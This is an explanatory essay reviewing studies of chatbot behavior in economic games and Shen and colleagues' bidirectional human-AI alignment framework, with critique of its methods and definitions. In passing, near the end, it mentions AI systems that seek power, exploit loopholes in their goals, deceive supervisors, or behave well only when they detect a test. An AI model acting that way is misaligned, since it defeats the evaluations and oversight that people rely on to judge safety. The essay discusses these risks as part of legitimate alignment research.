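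Training can fix some of this narrowness. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reached 0.93 of the human spread, though it ranked only 18th of 20 at predicting individuals. When Huang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on varied behavioral data, the models' match to the human distribution improved by 46–63%, with smaller gains for individuals.

BehaviorBench doesn't measure whether the newest models are generous, however. In most of its behavioral tasks, a model predicts or imitates people, while in the 2024 study ChatGPT said what it would do itself. A model could split every sum evenly and still predict correctly that a stranger would keep most of it. The beauty contest is the only game that models play on their own behalf, and they play it against records of human players. The best models won 17% of their sessions, but that measures how well they outguess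 people, which has little to do with generosity.

Conversational Turing tests work differently. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then choose the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt told it to act like an introverted young person who uses internet slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. The models' task was to pass as human, and the judges could ask whatever they liked. The 2024 study did not tell ChatGPT to seem human, and it used a formula to judge a single move. Passing either test doesn't show that a model would be useful as a caregiver.

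### Would a generous chatbot make a good negotiator?

If a chatbot's generosity is real, stable and unaffected by wording, dispute resolution looks like the most promising of the three jobs. In the 2024 study, ChatGPT-4 produced a higher combined payoff for the two sides than human players did in all five roles where the total could change. A tendency toward even splits and larger totals is a reasonable starting point for a mediator.

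Mei and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4 earned less for itself than people did in every two-sided role outside the ultimatum game, and more for its partner in all of them. If it negotiated this way for a client, it would be settling for too little. When Mei remarks on trust, he doesn't specify whose trust he means. These results give the client less reason to trust a chatbot negotiator and the other side more.

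The case for caregiving is the weakest. No game in the study requires a player to notice that someone is in pain or to be patient with them. One game does test trust, but only narrowly. According to *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, such games reduce trust to a few numerical choices with fixed payoffs.

Real jobs also involve people who know they are dealing with AI, and their beliefs about it can change how they act. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* examines this problem. The person giving the instructions may also not want fairness, and a generous default is little protection against a user who asks for something else. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that delegating to AI can make people less honest, and it includes experiments where participants told AI agents how to report income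 in a tax-evasion game.

Mei and colleagues proposed fitting future tests to the specific tasks people give a chatbot. A test for a negotiator would require the chatbot to bargain on a client's behalf with an opponent who can walk away.

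## What is bidirectional human-AI alignment, and is it a better way to define the problem?

The bidirectional view counts people's adjustment to AI as half of alignment. As a map of research, it brings together work from fields that had little contact with each other. It is weaker as a definition of alignment, because agreement between people and an AI system can increase when people give up objecting as well as when the system improves.

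### How the review was made

Shen and colleagues first posted their review in June 2024. They followed PRISMA, a guideline for systematic reviews under which researchers report how many papers they found and how many they dropped at each stage. They started with 34,213 papers, mostly published between January 2019 and January 2024 at leading conferences in human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. A keyword screen cut these to 2,136.

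According to their appendix, the screen kept any paper with at least one listed keyword in its title or abstract. That can't be the whole rule, because the list includes "model" and "algorithm", and far more than 6% of machine-learning papers use one of those words in the abstract. The team probably required some combination of terms, but nobody could repeat the search from the description.

The researchers then screened titles and abstracts and kept the 411 papers that might help answer any of six questions, such as which human values others had tried to build into AI. Shen read the abstracts and introductions of all 411 and labeled the papers by topic. Twelve teammates divided the same papers among themselves by expertise, so each paper had two readers.

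Shen drafted the framework from these labels, and the teammates and advisers revised it. (Mei's listed contribution was to the definitions and to the half about fitting AI to people.) Two researchers then labeled each paper again using the finished categories, and agreed 78% of the time. That sounds respectable, but it makes no allowance for luck. If two people each ticked a category at random for one paper in ten, they would agree at a rate of

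0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

mostly because both had left the box empty. How good 78% is depends on how rare the categories were.

### From review to position paper

The work appeared in the position paper track at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2025. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) open *Position* by recommending that researchers define "alignment" explicitly, in a way that allows for a changing, two-way relationship between people and AI. They still include the survey of more than 400 papers, but now use it to support that argument. The number of authors fell from 24 to 21, with Mei still among them, and "aligning humans to AI" became "aligning humans with AI".

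"Position paper" is the more accurate label, because counting papers can show what researchers have neglected but can't settle what "alignment" ought to mean.

### The two directions

The framework divides each direction into two research questions. One question on the AI side is which human values researchers have studied and how people can express them. People usually express values explicitly, by writing principles or rating a model's answers. The review also includes less obvious methods, such as TaleBrush, a 2022 tool from John Joon Young Chung and colleagues that lets people steer a story-writing model with sketches.

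The other question on the AI side is how to build those values in. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, is a good example from the papers the review cites. Software that flags toxic comments usually learns from the majority vote of the people who labeled its training data, so the minority's view disappears. With jury learning, the person in charge of the software chooses a jury, perhaps of 12, and decides which groups it should represent. The model predicts how each juror would vote and bases its decision on the predicted votes. Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) report in their NeurIPS tutorial, *Human-AI Alignment*, that the juries people chose changed 14% of decisions compared with a standard classifier.

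On the human side, the framework covers how people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI. Shen and Huang had found that explanations that AI developers considered effective didn't help ordinary people detect a system's errors. Carton, Mei and Resnick reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about software that detects toxic comments.

The remaining question is how people and society change their behavior in response to AI. In a study by Li and colleagues included in the review, AI assistance changed how people wrote, how well they wrote and how they saw the task. This part of the framework is very broad, also covering AI tutors for public speaking, job losses and regulation.

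### What should AI be aligned with?

Shen and colleagues list six possible goals for alignment, drawing on a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. The goals can require different things even in a simple case. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to write an essay that she will hand in as her own:

| Goal | The AI does what... | What the chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | I tell it to do | Write the essay |
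| Intentions | I mean it to do | Write an essay that her teacher will believe is hers |
| Preferences | my behavior reveals I prefer | Write the essay, because she has always picked finished text over feedback |
| Desires | I would want if I were rational and informed | Help her plan it, because she has a written exam in May |
| Interests | is objectively best for me | Teach her to write |
| Values | people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it | Decline to help her cheat |

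Her instructions conflict with her interests, since a chatbot that writes the essay leaves her no better prepared for the exam. Shen and colleagues follow Gabriel in choosing values as the goal of alignment. They add that these should be the values of many different groups, and concede that this leaves open which values to use and who picks them.

Mei's ChatGPT study belongs in the "preferences" row because an objective inferred from a chatbot's choices is a revealed preference. A chatbot could copy human choices perfectly and still do things that people think nobody should do.

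### What the literature neglects

To find out which values researchers had studied, the team started from a standard psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz and added values that people want in AI tools, such as usability, for a total of 69. According to the team's table, at least 26 of these values, including loyalty, health, obedience and protecting the environment, had not been examined in any of the 411 papers.

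Some of these gaps are doubtful. The table marks health as unstudied, but the review elsewhere cites a study on mental health. The team also excluded papers on art and design, so it's not surprising that they found nothing on "a world of beauty". The list also includes "accepting my portion in life", and it isn't obvious that AI research has suffered from ignoring this value.

The team's more useful finding is that most papers relied on explicit feedback and few used implicit feedback, such as the options people discard or what can be inferred from their wording. Mei's 2016 paper on how people install and delete apps used this kind of evidence.

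*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) argues against aligning AI by observing people's preferences before deployment, because doing so can build human biases into the model. As with the gambling app, developers also need some basis other than people's behavior for deciding whether to encourage it.

The team also found too little work on teaching people about AI, on having people evaluate AI systems, and on working with AI that is at least as capable as its users. That last gap matters more now than it did in January 2024. They also found little on society's reactions to AI, which may be because they searched computing conferences. Their original collection had nothing on AI regulation, so they filled that category with papers from AI ethics conferences. Lawyers and economists may have written about the subject elsewhere. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the focus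 on computing as a limitation.

For near-term research, they propose better ways for people to state what they want, such as democratic procedures for combining a group's values and interfaces that draw out people's preferences through conversation. They next propose methods for updating AI as people change, and tools for checking work that the user couldn't have done alone. For the long term, they want systems that people can interrupt and correct, and simulated exercises to train human supervisors. They also suggest checking a model's honesty by inspecting its internal activity, which they compare to a polygraph test, although polygraphs have a reputation for being unreliable.

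### Does the argument work?

Reduced to its steps, the case for the bidirectional view is:

1. Alignment research treats alignment as static and one-way.
2. People's values change as they use AI.
3. Therefore, alignment must include people's adaptation to AI.

Direct published criticism of this argument is hard to find, and any objection below without a name attached has no published critic behind it.

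The review offers weak support for its claim that the field is static. In the abstract, it cites Wikipedia's article on AI alignment. A count of how many of the 411 papers study change over time would have been much better evidence. The framework even has a category for "online" alignment, in which a system learns from users' feedback in real time. Two years later, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about static preferences in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, so the description probably fits a lot of the field. They aren't entirely independent, though, because one of them, Tongshuang Wu, has co-organized events on bidirectional alignment.

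Technical researchers had already begun to study changing preferences. Micah Carroll and colleagues published a paper on them in 2024, just after the review's cutoff, and the review cites it. In the usual setup, a fixed reward function R(s, a) scores an action a in a situation s. As the Shen and colleagues tutorial explains, Carroll's version adds the person's state of mind, θ:

R_θ(s, a)

Here θ covers anything that affects how the person judges the action, including beliefs and emotions, and the AI's own actions can change it.

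For example, a user of a video app might rate a month of piano lessons 8 out of 10 today and a month of celebrity gossip 3. After a month of gossip, she might rate the lessons 2 and the gossip 9. If the app aims for the highest rating at the end of the month, it should show her gossip. If it goes by today's ratings, it should show her lessons, but it would also ignore any change of mind she had for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues compare several ways of defining alignment in such cases.

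This work covers much of what Shen and colleagues mean by a changing relationship. It doesn't cover helping the user notice how the app is affecting her, which belongs to the human half of their framework.

The evidence that AI use changes people's values is thin. The review's main example is the writing study, which found changes in behavior, performance and perceptions. But the review adopts Schwartz's definition, under which a value is a belief that "transcends specific situations". Someone can draft emails differently with a chatbot and still care about the same things. Shen and colleagues write that AI's effect on human values "remains uncertain". Such an effect is plausible, and years of heavy AI use may well reveal it.

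Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. An AI system could keep up with people's changing values without people having to adapt to it. For example, a thermostat can be adjusted for someone who likes the house a little warmer every winter, without that person having to adapt to the thermostat.

The argument also needs the premise that alignment will fail unless people learn something. Shen and colleagues supply it when they point out that people need to understand AI to specify what they want from it, and that checking its work becomes harder as AI becomes more capable. This is a better argument than the one about changing values, and it would hold even if nobody's values changed.

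### Who has to adapt?

"Aligning humans to AI" sounds like a plan to make people put up with whatever AI companies build. Some of the review's wording encourages this reading. For instance, its section on society's reactions to AI includes efforts to "re-calibrate societal acceptance, and manage potential backlash", even though the backlash is sometimes right.

Shen and colleagues can fairly reply that they aren't asking people to surrender. Their definition includes critiquing AI as well as adapting to it, their framework covers audits and regulation, and they want people to be able to spot risky behavior and stop it. The 2025 version also softens the phrase by changing "to" to "with".

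Measuring alignment is still a problem. Suppose a loan officer disagrees with an AI system's recommendation in 30 cases out of 100 in January, and in 5 out of 100 by June. The system may have learned from her corrections, or she may have got tired of filling in the override form, and the agreement rate would be 95% in both cases. To judge whether this is progress, a researcher needs a standard that depends on neither of them, such as whether the borrowers repaid.

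The worry that AI will shape people's values is harder to answer. Shen and colleagues suggest forecasting how human values will evolve and preparing AI systems in advance. But a company that forecasts its users' values and also runs the product they talk to every day is well placed to influence those values to match its forecast.

*Co-Alignment* (2025) shows both the appeal of mutual adaptation and this difficulty. It describes a method in which both sides adapt, and reports a 23% gain in robustness under unfamiliar conditions. The method limits adaptation with a "KL budget", which caps a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. This can keep a change small but doesn't ensure that it is an improvement. The experiments used stand-ins for people, so they can't show whether real users would be better off. The paper also describes the right limits on AI's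 influence over human thinking as an open question.

### Does the wider term blur the aim?

For many researchers, the point of alignment is to stop very capable systems from doing serious harm. The review also discusses systems that seek power or exploit loopholes in their goals, and it lists existential risk among the challenges. At the NeurIPS tutorial, Shen and colleagues set aside 35 minutes for evaluation and oversight and another 20 for a safety argument by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

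Still, the term is broad enough to cover both an AI that deceives its supervisors and an AI that teaches public speaking. Eric Gilbert of the University of Michigan, who gave feedback on the review, wrote in the title of a 2024 paper that the "sensible kind" of alignment "Is Just Human-Centered Computing". If he is right, human-centered computing already covered much of the human half of bidirectional alignment.

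The framework's breadth could also mislead people about safety. A company whose users are well trained, satisfied and properly skeptical could truthfully report progress on many of the 27 dimensions while failing on the most important one, because its model behaves well only when it detects a test.

It would be clearer to use "alignment" only for what an AI system aims at, and to measure people's understanding of the system separately, as something alignment depends on. The drawback is that machine-learning researchers might then keep leaving the human side to other fields, which Shen and colleagues are trying to change. Their framework is the better guide for planning research, but the narrower definition is better for deciding whether a particular system is safe to release.

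### The community around the idea

Shen has built a small research community around the term. In April 2025, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) brought it to CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, with *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. A workshop followed the same month at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. There, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, focused on techniques such as reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. The organizers report that the CHI session filled its room with more than 100 people and that the ICLR workshop received more than 100 submissions. ICLR (2025) also hosted a workshop on human-AI coevolution, which dealt with similar feedback loops, so interest extends beyond Shen's group.

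*Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-hour workshop planned for CHI 2026 in Barcelona. It covers four topics: which values should guide alignment, how to design interfaces for it, how to evaluate it, and how people and AI change together over time. Only two of the eleven organizers, Shen and Tiffany Knearem, co-wrote the original review. The others include researchers from OpenAI, Google, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

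Mei is not listed as an organizer of the CHI 2025 session, the ICLR workshop or the CHI 2026 workshop, and he did not present at the NeurIPS tutorial. In spring 2025, he helped organize the workshop on AI behavioral science.
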